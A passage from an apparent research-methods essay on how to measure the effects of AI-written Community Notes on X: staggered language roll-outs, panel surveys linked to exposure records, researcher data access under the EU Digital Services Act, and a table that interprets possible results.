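Suppose that before AI writers arrive, 50% of new Spanish-speaking raters stay active for six months, and afterwards 43% do. In Portuguese, where AI writers haven't started, the share falls from 48% to 46% over the same period. The estimated effect of AI writers is the 7-point drop in Spanish minus the 2-point drop in Portuguese, or a loss of 5 points.

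This comparison works only if the two languages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew in 2025 while the programme as a whole shrank, which is a reason to doubt that. An election or a war in one country would also distort the comparison.

The roll-out of Community Notes offers a model for studying AI-written context, because Twitter showed notes to everyone in the United States about two months before the rest of the world. Chuai and colleagues found that engagement with fact-checked posts fell after the worldwide expansion, whether the posts were misleading or not. The fall disappeared when they looked only at accounts that volunteers had checked both before and after, because it came from volunteers checking different accounts. AI writers and volunteers also choose different posts to check, so researchers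 could easily mistake that difference for an effect of AI-written notes. To avoid this, they should follow a fixed set of accounts, or a sample of false claims drawn independently of the notes.

The number of languages limits what such a study can prove. If a platform randomly picks three of six languages to go first, there are only 20 possible choices. Even the clearest harmful result, with all three early languages doing worse than all three late ones, would happen by luck 1 time in 20. A convincing study would need a dozen or more languages with enough volunteers in each.

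X can no longer introduce AI writers language by language, because its Community Writer already drafts in the language of each post. It could still cut AI quotas in a randomly chosen half of languages for six months, then swap the halves. Platforms that haven't yet opened their notes to AI could stagger the launch.

### A panel survey joined to exposure records

A panel, a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, is the best way to see how opinions develop. Researchers would survey several thousand X users every month for a year and, with their consent, obtain records of the notes and Grok replies that appeared on each person's screen. This could show what happens to people's trust after they see a note that the expert audit found wrong, and whether any lost trust recovers.

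Platforms record behaviour but not beliefs, so researchers have had to study the two separately. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used Facebook's testing tools to vary the comments that about a million people saw under posts, then measured beliefs in a separate survey experiment with the same posts and comments. A panel would link behaviour and beliefs for the same people.

The panel's weakness is that people don't see notes at random. Someone who follows many misleading accounts will see more notes than average and may also believe more false claims, so a simple comparison could make notes look harmful. People who distrust the platform may refuse to share their records or drop out. The records also show only that a note was on screen, not that anyone read it. Most of these problems shrink if the panel members are also in the withholding experiment, because chance then decides who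 sees AI notes. Dropouts would still be a problem if people who see AI notes leave the panel more often.

Researchers can recruit participants on X without the company's help. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) used ads to reach 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation, to test whether they could get those users to follow accurate sources. They also describe how X's restrictions on research data since its change of ownership have made such experiments harder.

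### The data researchers need

X already publishes some of the information an audit would need, including the enrolment records that Purnell used to identify AI accounts. Collaborative Notes would need their own category. X doesn't publish records of who saw which note, but an audit could use total views per note instead, which would let researchers give more weight to errors that more people saw. X must have these totals, because Miller and colleagues report the Community Writer's share of views.

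Deleted notes are the other gap. According to documentation from when the programme was called Birdwatch, the data releases cover only notes at least 48 hours old, and they omit the text of deleted notes but keep their status history. If those rules still apply, a note that the Community Writer deletes within two days never appears in full. That matters little for an audit of displayed notes, but it would hide many failures from anyone studying how often AI writers make errors in their drafts. To study those errors, researchers would need X to keep an archive of deleted notes.

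Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates the largest platforms, gives researchers two ways to request more data. Independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is publicly visible on a platform. Researchers at research institutions can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public, such as exposure records. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections, and the results must be free to read. The regulator has 80 working days to pass on the request or explain why it can't. A platform may propose changes, but it can't refuse on commercial grounds, which should affect only how it provides the data.

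By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and none had yet received any, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). An official told Brandstätter that the process was improving. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team recounts applying for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened. It learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed on five of seven criteria, including proof that its members qualified as vetted researchers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the legal, technical and organisational barriers that remain.

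A court and the European Commission have pushed X to give researchers more access to its public data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to its public data, without quotas, until the end of June, for research ahead of the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*, 2026). In July the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access, screen them faster and stop forbidding them to collect public data automatically. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to do this. The Commission acknowledges that the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

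The act provides access to data, so it probably can't compel a platform to hide notes from some users. But a vetted researcher could ask for the records of a test the platform has already run, such as X's random second notes. The requirement to study risks in the EU may also exclude research only about American politics, the subject of many of the disputed notes.

### What each result would mean

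Researchers should write down what they would conclude from each pattern of results before they see any data. Otherwise, a company could cite only the drop in the spread of false posts from a study, while its critics cite only the drop in trust. Mixed results are likely because the five outcomes can change independently, and some look good on one measure and bad on another.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it would support |
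|---|---|
| AI notes are as accurate as human ones. People believe fewer false claims and no fewer true ones. Trust follows accuracy, false posts spread less, and volunteers stay. | More AI-written context helps, and platforms should allow more of it. |
| Beliefs become more accurate, but trust in notes falls although the notes are reliable. | Readers benefit now while underrating the source. Platforms should publish audit results, and researchers should check whether the benefit fades as trust falls. |
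| Belief in false claims and belief in true claims fall by similar amounts. | The notes spread general scepticism. Where most claims people see are true, this does net harm. |
| Trust in notes rises while audited accuracy falls. | Readers are relying on notes too much. Platforms should limit AI writers until accuracy recovers, even if surveys show satisfaction. |
| People believe fewer of the false claims that have notes, but more of those that don't. | Readers take a missing note as approval. The net effect depends on how many false posts get notes. |
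| False posts spread less, but people's beliefs don't change. | Notes limit how many people see a falsehood without persuading those who do. |
| Readers do better, but raters and human writers leave faster where AI writes more. | The gain may not last, because AI notes need human raters. Platforms should limit AI's share or reserve some posts for volunteers. |
| AI notes are accurate on settled subjects and often wrong on breaking news or video. | AI should write more on the former and wait for better evidence on the latter. A single average error rate would be misleading. |
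| Nothing changes, and the two groups saw nearly the same notes. | The study was too weak to support any conclusion. |
| Nothing changes, although one group saw many more AI notes and the estimates are precise. | Extra AI notes do little for readers in either direction, and their cost in raters' time is hard to justify. |
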